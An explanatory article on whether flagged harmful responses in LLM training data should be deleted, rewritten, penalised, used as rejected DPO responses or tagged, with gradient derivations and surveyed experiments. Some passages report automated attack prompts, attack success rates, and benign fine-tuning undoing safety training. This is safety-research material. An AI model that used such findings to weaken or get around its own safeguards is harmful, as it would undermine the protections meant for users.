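# Keeping or removing harmful examples in preference and fine-tuning data

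## What can be done with a response flagged as harmful

Developers train language models on large collections of text, and later on example conversations that show how an assistant should answer. Some of this material is harmful. It may insult or threaten people, or help a user with something no assistant should help with. A *flagged response* is one that a classifier, another language model or a human annotator has marked as harmful. The developer can delete it so that the model never trains on it, which is called removal or filtering, or keep it as an example of what the model should not say.

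"Keeping" a harmful response in the data can mean three things. A developer can penalise the text, so that training makes the model less likely to produce it; below, *negative example* refers only to text used this way. A developer can also label the text and train on it in the ordinary way. If the text is neither penalised nor labelled, the model is trained to imitate it. Evidence about one of these practices may not hold for another.

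### How training changes what a model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on what came before:

P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

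If the tokens in a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the response has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. The software produces text by repeatedly picking a token according to the probabilities and appending it.

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce a *loss*, which measures error. The usual loss for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is about 0.1 if the model gave the token that came next a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave that token a probability of 0.01. Reducing this loss raises the probability of the text in the training set, whether or not that text is true or safe.

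According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining applies this loss to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The result is a base model that continues text but does not yet answer questions reliably. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows a large base model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with unrelated text about plant breeders' rights.

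Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train with the same loss as before, except that they usually mask the prompt so that the model learns to produce only the response. A masked prompt can contain an unsafe request without teaching the model to make such requests, but the model learns to write whatever the response contains.

Preference training uses comparisons instead. Each example is a *preference pair*, which consists of one prompt and two responses, with the *chosen* response marked as better than the *rejected* one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to predict these judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes direct preference optimization (DPO) as a way to avoid the separate reward model.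 DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, and measures the change against a frozen copy of the model called the *reference model*.

### Where the flags come from

Small classifiers can flag harmful text with little compute. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored their training text with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic, meaning roughly that it is rude or hostile enough to drive people out of a discussion. Because Detoxify was trained on short comments, they split documents into sentences and scored each one. A classifier can also follow a simpler filter. To find text on dangerous biology, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, first ran a keyword list over every document. About 92% of the pretraining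 documents passed without further review, and a trained classifier could then check the rest and remove the keyword list's flag.

Language models can also judge whether a response is harmful. In *Two to Tango*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a language model a prompt and a response, and it returns a harmfulness score from 0 to 5 with a brief reason. Scores of 3 or higher count as unsafe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text with both a language model and a smaller classifier, and kept the higher score to miss as little unsafe text as possible. Taking the higher score also flags more harmless text.

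People still do some of the safety labelling. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, describes labels from automated tools, in-house annotators and outside specialists, with all of the people trained for the task. A thumbs-down from a user is a rougher signal, because it may mean only that the answer was dull. Similarly, the "rejected" response in a preference pair is the one judged worse, and it may not be harmful.

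### One record, five treatments

In a hypothetical preference record, a user asks for help getting into a former partner's email account. One response complies, and the other declines and explains that the account belongs to someone else. A language-model judge flags the first response as harmful.

**A developer can delete the response.** Korbak and colleagues define filtering as the ordinary training objective set to zero for any document that scores below a threshold, so the deleted text contributes nothing to the update. If the developer deletes only the compliant answer, the refusal can stay as an SFT target, and training raises the probability of declining. If the developer deletes the whole record, the model learns nothing from it about such requests. Training does not push directly against the compliant answer in either case. Developers often combine deletion with other training. For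 example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and sensitive personal data out of pretraining text, then training a separate safety model whose behaviour the developer merged into the final one.

A flagged response can be **rewritten**. Maini and colleagues had a language model rephrase harmful web pages to keep the information but explain the risks. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses and gives its reasons. In the invented record, this would replace the compliant answer with, for example, a short explanation of why breaking into someone's account does harm. Training then raises the probability of the replacement. This method deletes the original response and adds a new positive example, so the result depends heavily on the quality of the rewrite.

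**Penalising the answer alone** keeps the compliant answer in the data but trains the model to make it less likely, without using a refusal. An *unlikelihood loss* does this by lowering the probability of each token in the answer. Chen and colleagues describe a related correction that subtracts the harmful answer's gradient, the direction of change that would have made the answer more likely. Because probabilities add up to one, lowering the answer's probability raises that of other continuations, but the penalty does not specify which. The model may become more likely to refuse, but it may equally become more likely to give the same help in different words or to produce nonsense.

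**A flagged response can become the rejected half of a preference pair.** A refusal is the chosen response, and DPO widens the gap between its probability and that of the compliant answer. Unlike a penalty alone, this gives the model a response to favor, but it doesn't guarantee that the refusal becomes more likely. Lambert points out that the gap can grow while both probabilities fall, as long as the rejected response's probability falls further.

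**A developer can keep the response as training text and mark it with a tag or warning.** In *conditional training*, Korbak and colleagues marked each sentence of the training text as good or bad, and the developer supplies the good marker when the model is in use. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that inserts a warning tag throughout harmful documents, with a 5% chance at each token position. When the model later generates text, a search procedure drops candidate continuations that make the tag a likely next token. A developer could also put a plain sentence before the compliant answer saying that no assistant should reply like this.

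All these versions use the ordinary loss on the harmful words. Training *raises* the probability of the compliant answer alongside its tag or warning, and the developer relies on that effect not spreading to contexts without the label. Labelling is therefore much closer to imitation than to a penalty, whatever the label's wording. Without any label, the compliant answer would be a plain SFT target, which Chen and colleagues rule out because it would train the model towards harmful behaviour.

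### The case for keeping

A developer who deletes the compliant answer loses the most specific information in the record, which is the exact output to avoid. Training on the refusal makes one good response more likely, but it makes the bad one less likely only indirectly, by drawing probability away from all other responses. If the model itself produced the flagged answer, that answer is also an example of a mistake the model actually makes, which hand-written good examples cannot provide.

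Deleting flagged responses also leaves less data to train on. Korbak and colleagues argue that filtering out all undesirable content severely damages a model's abilities and that high-quality text is already scarce. They also argue that less varied training data can make a model less robust and amplify social biases. They conclude that undesirable content should stay in the training data, with a training objective that discourages the model from imitating it.

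The boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour is hard to learn from examples on only one side. A model that sees only refusals may learn to refuse anything that sounds alarming. *Command A* reports that Cohere's developers balance refusals with harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary and structure, to teach the model when not to refuse. A preference pair does something similar for answers by contrasting two responses to the same request.

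Sam and colleagues offer some support for this side. Of the base models they compared, those pretrained only on safe text were the least safe under ordinary sampling. But they trained the other models on rewritten harmful text and refusals, with tags in some runs, and not on penalised harmful answers. The finding therefore counts against deletion alone, but it does not show that a penalty would have worked better.

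### The case for removal

Models acquire habits from the text they train on, so a developer who keeps harmful text is betting that the penalty or label will outweigh the exposure. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) argues that, for learning, texts included to show what not to do should count as positive examples. This claim is about warnings in ordinary training text, where the loss raises the probability of the harmful words, so it applies most directly to the fifth treatment and only by analogy to penalties. If the claim is right, the damage is also hard to repair. In the same work, neither prompting the model nor steering it as it wrote corrected the behaviour, and the only method that worked required access to training. Maini and colleagues argue more broadly that later safety training does not make a model unlearn what it learned in pretraining.

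Flags, moreover, are often wrong, and the treatments differ in what a wrong flag costs. Suppose the judge had flagged a perfectly good answer about recovering one's *own* email account. Deleting it would waste one useful example. Penalising it, or pairing it as the rejected response against a refusal, would train the model not to help people who deserve help. (A harmful answer that no one flags is a problem for all five treatments alike, since none of them ever reaches it.)

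Training against a flagged response can have unintended effects even when the flag is correct. A penalty makes one particular wording less likely but doesn't determine what replaces it. With a preference pair, training can succeed by widening the gap between the two responses even as the good one becomes less likely. Lambert reports that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to behaviour that appears nowhere in the training data, but adds that the practical effect is not well understood. Deleting the response doesn't shift probability in this way. Defenders of deletion can accept that it teaches the model less and still prefer it because its effects are easier for a developer to predict.

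### Harmful conduct and dangerous knowledge

Both cases treat harm as one thing, but it may include both harmful conduct, such as insulting a user or going along with an unsafe request, and dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure. A model may try to comply with a request without having any useful knowledge about it, or refuse despite having a great deal.

O'Brien and colleagues drew this distinction to explain results that seemed to conflict. They had filtered out text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The models lacked much of the targeted knowledge, showed no loss of unrelated abilities, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the filtered subject, using 300 million tokens. By their account, attackers could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.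 Yet other teams had filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, given their models safety training, and found them sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data.

To explain this, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise facts come from a small subset of documents, so a model trained without those documents lacks the facts. They suggest that rudeness or willingness to comply needs no precise knowledge and can emerge without any particular document, and that a model may need some exposure to such behaviour to resist it. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions on models that had not been instruction fine-tuned, and found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

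If the explanation holds, how to treat a flagged response depends on the training stage. Deleting one compliant answer from a fine-tuning set does little to remove facts the model already learned in pretraining, and penalising the answer may only make the model less inclined to state them. Filtering to limit what the model knows therefore belongs mainly in pretraining. Flagged responses in fine-tuning and preference data mostly affect how the model behaves, so the argument for keeping them is more likely to be right at those stages.

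## What the mathematics says a negative example does

Whether a penalty on a flagged response helps depends first on what it does to the model's next-token probabilities, and a little calculus is enough to work that out. A language model first computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / (sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary)

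Let p be the probability of the token a developer wants to penalise, and q the probability of some other token. Raising the penalised token's logit increases p at a rate of p(1 − p), while raising the other token's logit decreases p at a rate of pq. To reduce p, gradient descent therefore lowers the penalised token's logit and raises all the others, raising the logits of the most probable other tokens the most.

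If the downward push on the penalised token is s, each other token receives an upward push of s × q/(1 − p). The fraction q/(1 − p) is that token's share of the probability the penalised token does not hold, so the upward pushes add up to s. This is true of any loss that depends only on p, so such losses differ in the size of the push but not in its direction.

### How hard each loss pushes

*Reversed SFT* minimises log p instead of the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −log p. The slope of log p is 1/p, and multiplying that by p(1 − p) gives a push of 1 − p. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on how training changes a model's predictions, gives the same result and shows that every other token's logit moves by that other token's probability. The push is weak while the unwanted token is likely, approaches its full strength of 1 as the token disappears, and never fades, because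 log p has no lower limit.

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), to stop models from repeating themselves. Its slope with respect to the token's probability p is 1/(1 − p), so the push on the token's logit is p. The push is strong when the model is likely to write the token and fades as the token becomes less likely.

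A developer can also penalise the probability itself. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the push for a form of reinforcement learning in which a wrong answer receives a negative reward. If p is that probability, the push is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1.

| Probability of the unwanted token | Push from reversed SFT | Push from unlikelihood | Push from penalising p itself |
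|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

DPO has no column here because its push depends on two whole responses. It applies the reversed-SFT push to the rejected response, multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the gap between the responses grows.

### Whether unlikelihood gradients explode

Several papers warn that unlikelihood gradients become very large when the model gives the penalised token a high probability, p. The warning looks plausible because the gradient on every other token's logit contains the factor p/(1 − p), which has no upper limit. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this factor is 99 when p = 0.99, concludes that the gradient on all the other logits is about 100 times its usual size, and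 recommends giving the penalty a very small weight, such as 0.0001.

The calculation leaves out q, which the factor multiplies. If one token has a probability of 0.99, all the others together have only 0.01. If two tokens split that remainder, with probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002, their logits receive pushes of 0.79 and 0.20, which add up to 0.99. In general, q can't exceed 1 − p, so no single push can exceed p. The loss itself is unbounded (about 4.6 at p = 0.99 and 9.2 at p = 0.9999), but gradient descent uses only its slope.

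Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, also write that the unlikelihood gradient on the good token explodes. But the same bound applies to their formula, so the penalty adds at most its developer-chosen weight to that gradient. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe gradient explosions in the main text of *Negative Self-Distillation*, but in the appendix they find that the gradient on the penalised logit grows only linearly with p.

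Pei and colleagues have a better argument for caution. The tokens that a model predicts with more than 90% confidence are mostly punctuation, fixed phrases and other trivial parts of the language. A harmful answer about an email account contains many of them. An unlikelihood loss on the whole answer pushes hardest on these harmless tokens and may push much less on the words that make the answer harmful. Enough of this training could damage the model's ability to write at all.

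Their remedy first compares how likely a token is with and without a prompt that encourages bad reasoning, and penalises the token only if the bad prompt makes it likelier. It also reshapes the loss so that the push becomes p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which peaks at one eighth when p is two thirds and falls to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. They developed the method for mathematical reasoning, but the same problem arises whenever someone penalises a whole response token by token.

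Even when each push on the logits is bounded, it passes through the network to reach the weights, and thousands of modest pushes in the same direction can add up to a large, damaging change. A program that computes 1/(1 − p) literally can also divide by zero when p rounds to 1. So a small penalty weight may still be sensible, even though the argument from the factor of 99 is wrong.

### Where the probability goes

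A toy model receives the request for help getting into a former partner's email account. It has only three possible first tokens. One opens a refusal, one opens the harmful answer, and one opens something else. The developer takes one unlikelihood step of size 1 on the token that opens the harmful answer.

| First token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
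| Refusal | 0.60 | +0.257 | 0.70 |
| Harmful start | 0.30 | −0.300 | 0.20 |
| Other | 0.10 | +0.043 | 0.09 |

The penalty lowered the penalized token's probability, and all of the freed probability went to the refusal. The third token's probability also fell slightly, although its logit rose, because its exponentiated score grew by about 4% while the total that the model divides by grew by about 10%.

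Deleting the harmful token from the vocabulary would have kept the other two at their ratio of 6 to 1, with probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14, but the gradient step widened the ratio to about 7.4 to 1. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a rich-get-richer dynamic and, following Ren and Sutherland, calls it the *squeezing effect*. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves more generally that when a negative update in reinforcement learning penalises a token, the logit of the most likely alternative rises the most.

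The proof doesn't depend on what the likeliest alternative is. Suppose now that the token with probability 0.6 opens a different harmful answer, and the refusal has probability 0.1. By the same arithmetic, the second harmful start rises from 0.60 to 0.70 and the refusal falls from 0.10 to about 0.095, so the total probability of a harmful start rises from 0.900 to 0.905. This can happen because the penalty lowers the probability of the penalized token without specifying which alternative should become more likely.

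Adding a good example fixes this, but most of the benefit comes from the good example. The table below continues the second case. Harmful start A has an initial probability of 0.3, and B has 0.6. Each row shows the result of one step from the initial probabilities, with a weight of 1 on every loss.

| Training step | Refusal | Harmful start A | Harmful start B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
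| Unlikelihood on A | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| SFT on the refusal | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| SFT on the refusal, unlikelihood on A | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Unlikelihood on A and B | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Training on the refusal alone triples its probability. Adding the penalty on A moves probability from A to B and leaves the refusal very slightly less likely than it was without the penalty. B still falls overall, from 0.60 to 0.50, and Welleck and colleagues' formula for the combined loss explains why. With equal weights, the combined loss raises the unrelated tokens' logits only if the penalised token has a probability above 0.5. Below that, the good example lowers those logits more than the penalty raises them.

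In the last row, A ends up more likely than before even though it is penalised. The penalty on A lowers A's logit by 0.30, but the penalty on B raises it by 0.45. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that an unlikelihood loss can promote one of the tokens it penalises when it penalises several at the same position. The paper gives the possible promotion no upper limit, but the bound from the previous section applies here too and keeps it below 1. Penalising both harmful starts still helps the refusal more than penalising A alone.

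Squeezing is harmless, or even useful, if the model's next choice is a good one. Pei and colleagues cite work on reasoning in which training only on negative signals preserved what the model was already confident about. By the same logic, a penalty should be safer if the model has already learned to refuse than if its next choice is another way of complying.

The strength of each push matters more when a developer repeats it. In the toy model, four steps of reversed SFT take a token from 0.30 to about 0.0005, while unlikelihood needs roughly a thousand. At that probability the model rarely produces the token, yet reversed SFT still pushes it down at almost full strength. In a real network, those pushes keep changing parameters that the model also uses for other text. *Negative preference optimization* is one method that addresses this, by scaling reversed SFT with a factor that shrinks as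 the unwanted output becomes less likely.

### What DPO does with the rejected response

The gap that DPO widens is the change in the chosen response's log-probability since training began, minus the same change for the rejected response:

gap = [log P(chosen) − log P_ref(chosen)] − [log P(rejected) − log P_ref(rejected)]

P_ref is the probability under the reference model. The loss puts the gap through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

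loss = −log σ(β × gap)

gradient = −β × σ(−β × gap) × [gradient of log P(chosen) − gradient of log P(rejected)]

The developer sets the constant β, which controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives 0.03 to 0.1 as a common range. A step against this gradient is an SFT step on the chosen response plus a reversed SFT step on the rejected one, both multiplied by β and the sigmoid weight.

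At the start of training, the gap is zero and the weight is 0.5. With β at 0.1, the weight falls to about 0.12 at a gap of 20 and to below 0.01 at a gap of 50. If the model has moved the wrong way, to a gap of −20, the weight rises to 0.88. A gap of 20 means the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 485 million. Small changes per token can produce a gap this large because they add up over the whole response. If the probability of the chosen response doesn't change, the gap reaches 20 when each token in a 100-token rejected response becomes about 18% less likely.

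The weight depends on how far the model has moved, not on how likely the rejected response was initially. A harmful answer that the model would almost never write starts with the same weight of 0.5 as one it writes often. Unlikelihood training would give the rare answer very little weight.

Pairing also changes which tokens DPO affects. If both responses to a prompt begin with the same words, the two halves of the gradient cancel there. Where the responses first differ, DPO raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged. Tuan and Wang reach a similar result by assuming that the model's predictions for the two responses are close, concluding that DPO mostly exchanges probability between the chosen and rejected tokens. Unlikelihood also moves all the other tokens. After the first difference, DPO applies SFT to the chosen response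 and reversed SFT to the rejected one.

In the earlier case with two harmful starts, suppose a DPO pair that prefers the refusal to A raises the refusal's logit by 0.3 and lowers A's by 0.3. The refusal rises from 0.10 to 0.14 and A falls from 0.30 to 0.23. B rises from 0.60 to 0.63, even though the pair doesn't change its logit, because A lost more than the refusal gained. The total probability of a harmful start still falls, from 0.90 to 0.86, because the pair also raises the refusal's logit. Penalizing A alone increased that total.

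For a single pair in this toy setting, the chosen response always becomes more likely. Lambert describes likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the chosen response falls. This must therefore come from something the toy setting leaves out, such as weights that both responses share.

### The distribution DPO aims for

The gradient describes one step. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also works out where training would end if it minimised the loss completely. Fix a prompt and consider two responses, a and b. Let W(a) be the share of chosen responses that are a, and L(a) the share of rejected responses that are a. If the dataset draws the two halves of each pair independently, a beats b with frequency W(a) × L(b), and b beats a with frequency W(b) × L(a). DPO fits the data best when the odds it assigns to a beating b equal the ratio of these frequencies. Solving for the model's probabilities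 gives

optimal P(response) ∝ P_ref(response) × [W(response) / L(response)]^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities must still be rescaled to add up to one. DPO therefore multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by the ratio of how often it is chosen to how often it is rejected, raised to a power. When β is 0.1, the power is 10, so a response chosen twice as often as it is rejected has its probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling.

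The paper argues from this formula that the quality of the rejected responses may not matter much. Suppose two datasets have the same chosen responses, and their rejected responses differ only where chosen responses are rare. The ratio W/L can be close to zero there in both datasets, and the optimum is then about the same.

The effect of rejecting a harmful response depends partly on how likely the model is to produce it. If the reference model gives a response a probability of 0.001, reducing that probability to zero frees at most 0.001 for all other responses. The rejected response also takes up a place in the dataset that a more realistic mistake could have filled. Suppose a reference model refuses with probability 0.3, complies in a typical way with probability 0.699, and produces a bizarre threat with probability 0.001. Suppose also that the chosen responses are fixed at 90% refusals,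 9% typical compliance and 1% threats, and that β is 1 for simplicity.

| Rejected responses in the dataset | Optimal refusal | Optimal typical compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% refusals, 89% typical compliance, 1% threats | 0.974 | 0.026 |
| 10% refusals, 9% typical compliance, 81% threats | 0.794 | 0.206 |

Most of the improvement from 0.3 comes from the refusals among the chosen responses, which appear in both datasets. But filling the rejected half with threats leaves about eight times as much typical compliance as filling it with the model's usual mistake. At a β of 0.1, the difference almost vanishes at the optimum because the refusal's factor of 9 becomes about 3.5 billion and far outweighs the other factors. That favours the paper's argument. But real training usually stops far short of such an optimum, and before that point the result depends on which mistakes the pairs cover.

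Random samples from the current model also add little as rejected responses, but for a different reason. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* considers pairing fixed chosen responses with new rejected ones that the model generates during training. The gradient of a model's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, because raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others. The penalties on the rejected responses therefore cancel to a first approximation. This leaves SFT on the chosen responses plus a pull towards the reference model, and the two methods performed almost identically in the paper's experiments.

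However, a classifier or a person selects the flagged responses, so they are not a random sample. If the model generates many responses and the developer applies reversed SFT to every flagged one, the average gradient is the gradient of the log of the *total* probability of a flagged response. The penalty then pushes down harmful answers as a group. In the example with two harmful starts, both harmful logits fall and only the refusal's rises. This requires fresh samples and a flagger that catches every kind of harmful answer. If the flagger misses B, the developer penalises only A, as before.

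Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, ask which rejected responses would take DPO to a particular target model. They assume that the chosen responses come from the reference model itself, which is roughly true when the developer has already fine-tuned it on them. The ideal rejected distribution is then

ideal L(response) ∝ P_ref(response) × [P_ref(response) / P_target(response)]^β

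The optimum from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* leads to the same formula when W equals P_ref. If the reference model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, the target is 1% and β is 0.1, then only about 12% of the ideal rejected responses are harmful, compared with 10% of the chosen ones. This small difference is enough because training to the optimum magnifies it. Safety datasets usually differ greatly from this ideal. If every rejected response is harmful and no chosen response is, the ratio of chosen to rejected probability is zero for harmful answers, and the loss has no finite minimum. Training can widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses indefinitely, with a gradient weight that shrinks but never reaches zero.

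### What the theory assumes

The single-step formulas assume that each logit can be adjusted independently. They also assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale updates by the size of recent gradients. A fading push may therefore fade less in practice than the table of strengths suggests, particularly if the penalty is the only loss.

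The formula for the DPO optimum requires more assumptions. The chosen and rejected responses must be independent draws, but real pairs are often related, for example when someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one. The formula also assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training has fully minimised the loss. It depends on how often each response appears, but a typical dataset contains a long response only once. Won and colleagues assume a dataset large enough to cover all possible responses, and say that this allows the result to carry over from training to testing.

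Flagged responses cover only a small fraction of what a model might write. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves that DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that is absent from the data, but the proof assumes that each response can be adjusted independently of the others. Under that assumption, penalising one harmful answer would leave a paraphrase of it untouched, apart from a small shift when the probabilities rescale. Developers use negative examples because they expect the penalty to affect similar responses too.

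Real networks reuse the same weights for every prompt, so a push on one prompt also moves the logits on others. For a small step, the movement on a second prompt is roughly the push on the first multiplied by how strongly the same weights influence both. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* notes that a badly aimed negative push can spread to other examples in this way. Penalising the answer about the former partner's email might make the model less willing to help with breaking into a bank account, or with recovering the user's *own* email, or both. Which of these happens depends on how much the prompts overlap inside the network, and the formula for the loss doesn't include that overlap.

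## Pretraining experiments that keep, remove or tag toxic text

Researchers have pretrained several copies of a model on the same corpus, changing only how they treat the unwanted text, to measure how a penalty, a tag or a deletion affects what the model writes in situations its training data never covered. These effects can't be worked out from the formulas for a single training step. Pretraining gives researchers unusual control, because they know everything the model was trained on. It is also expensive, so the models they train from scratch are small by current standards, with between 61 million and 6.9 billion weights.

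### Five methods on the same corpus

Korbak and colleagues compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives, training models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens of text. They did this for three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. An automatic tool scored every sentence or line of code, and each alternative used the scores differently.

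| Method | What it does with badly scored text |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Deletes documents with a bad average score and repeats the rest to reach the same number of tokens |
| Conditional training | Puts a "bad" tag before each bad sentence and a "good" tag before the others |
| Unlikelihood | Penalises every token in a bad sentence and trains normally on the others |
| Reward-weighted regression | Trains on every sentence but gives worse ones less weight |
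| Advantage-weighted regression | Weights each token by how far the sentence's score differs from the score the model expected |

Each model then generated 4,096 short texts without a prompt, and the same classifier scored them. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a fall of about 92%. Filtering came second on toxicity and first on code style. The two weighting methods improved the scores only slightly. Unlikelihood reduced toxicity substantially but had little effect on personal information or code style. Because the classifier that labelled the training text also scored the output, the toxicity scores don't count any toxicity it misses.

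Conditional training also preserved general ability best. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the tagged models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary ones. Filtering did worse on two of the three tasks, personal information and code. On both, it moved the model's predictions furthest from those of a much larger model (GPT-3 for personal information and Codex, a programming model, for code). The result for code is mixed, though, because filtering was the only method that matched ordinary pretraining on a programming test that allowed 100 attempts per problem.

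The researchers also attacked the models with prompts meant to draw out offensive text. Another language model wrote these prompts over ten rounds, using the most successful earlier ones as examples. The most effective prompt against the unlikelihood model produced an average toxicity of 0.008, compared with 0.16 for conditional training and 0.96 for ordinary pretraining. However, unlikelihood was the least robust of all the methods when the attacks targeted personal information. The attacks improved against every method, and the scores were still rising after ten rounds.

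The model trained with unlikelihood was robust on toxicity but had very low accuracy on LAMBADA. Some of its apparent robustness may be lost ability, since a model that struggles to continue a passage may also struggle to continue an insult.

The low threshold for toxicity may explain the damage. In the toxicity task, the penalty applied to any sentence that the classifier gave a toxicity probability above 0.00078, so even a sentence rated 99.9% likely to be harmless could be penalized. In the personal information task, the penalty applied only where the tool had found personal information, and the unlikelihood model matched ordinary pretraining on LAMBADA. The penalty had the same weight in both tasks.

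The size of the unlikelihood push probably made this worse. The push on a token equals the token's probability, so it is almost zero in an untrained model, which spreads its probability over about 50,000 tokens. As the model learns common words and phrases from the good sentences, the push grows and lowers the probability of those same words wherever they appear in the bad sentences. Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, their result is stronger evidence against penalising loosely flagged text than against penalties in general.

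### Adding toxic text, then detoxifying the model

These measurements describe models straight after pretraining, but developers usually train a model further before releasing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic text in pretraining makes that later training easier. They used OLMo-1B, an open model design with about a billion weights. The clean text came from C4, a filtered web corpus, and the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, from none to 25%, training two models on each mixture. They didn't tag or penalise the posts, so the models learned to imitate them.

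As expected, adding 4chan text made the base models more toxic. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, average output toxicity rose from 41.4 out of 100 with no 4chan text to 49.5 with 10%. After further training, the model with 10% 4chan text was less toxic than the model with none. The next table gives toxicity after SFT on general instruction data and after DPO on general preference data. Real Toxicity Prompts is a set of sentence openings chosen because they tend to produce toxic continuations.

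| 4chan share | SFT, ToxiGen | SFT, Real Toxicity Prompts | DPO, ToxiGen | DPO, Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

With DPO, a 10% share of 4chan text more than halved toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts, but with SFT the best mixture improved on the clean model by only about two points. The benefit levelled off between 10% and 15% and had begun to shrink by 20%, although the 20% models were still less toxic than those trained only on clean text.

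Li and colleagues also tried steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text, without changing its weights. The best results again came with 10% toxic text in the pretraining data. They argue that a model must be trained on enough toxic text to represent toxicity clearly, and that a clear representation is easier to suppress.

Strong steering damages a model's general language ability, so the fairest comparison is between models with similar damage. With weak steering, the 10% model beat the clean one on both tests at nearly the same language loss (16.3 against 36.3 on ToxiGen, and 20.1 against 24.8 on Real Toxicity Prompts). With heavier steering, which raised both models' loss to nearly 2.9, the 10% model was still much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

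The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. With strong steering, an automated search for attack prompts succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests against the 10% model and 46% against the clean model. This difference of 15 requests could easily be chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

Tagging did less well in tests by Li and colleagues than in the earlier comparison. They tested two methods that attach a toxicity score or a plain label to each sentence during pretraining. These scored 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen, but 28.3 and 30.1 on Real Toxicity Prompts, where the untreated clean model scored 31.2.

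### Deleting, rewriting and tagging harmful text

Maini and colleagues studied a wider range of harmful text, including hacking, fraud and harassment. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on instructions that included refusals. After this, nearly all the models refused nearly all unsafe requests. Further fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no unsafe content, undid much of the safety training in the model pretrained on ordinary web text. The attack success rate, the share of unsafe requests that a model complies with, now differed widely between models.

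| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with the safest score, 0 out of 5 | 43.8% |
| The safest text plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal dialogues made from text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| The same plus lessons on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
| The full recipe, with warning tags in harmful text | about 8% |

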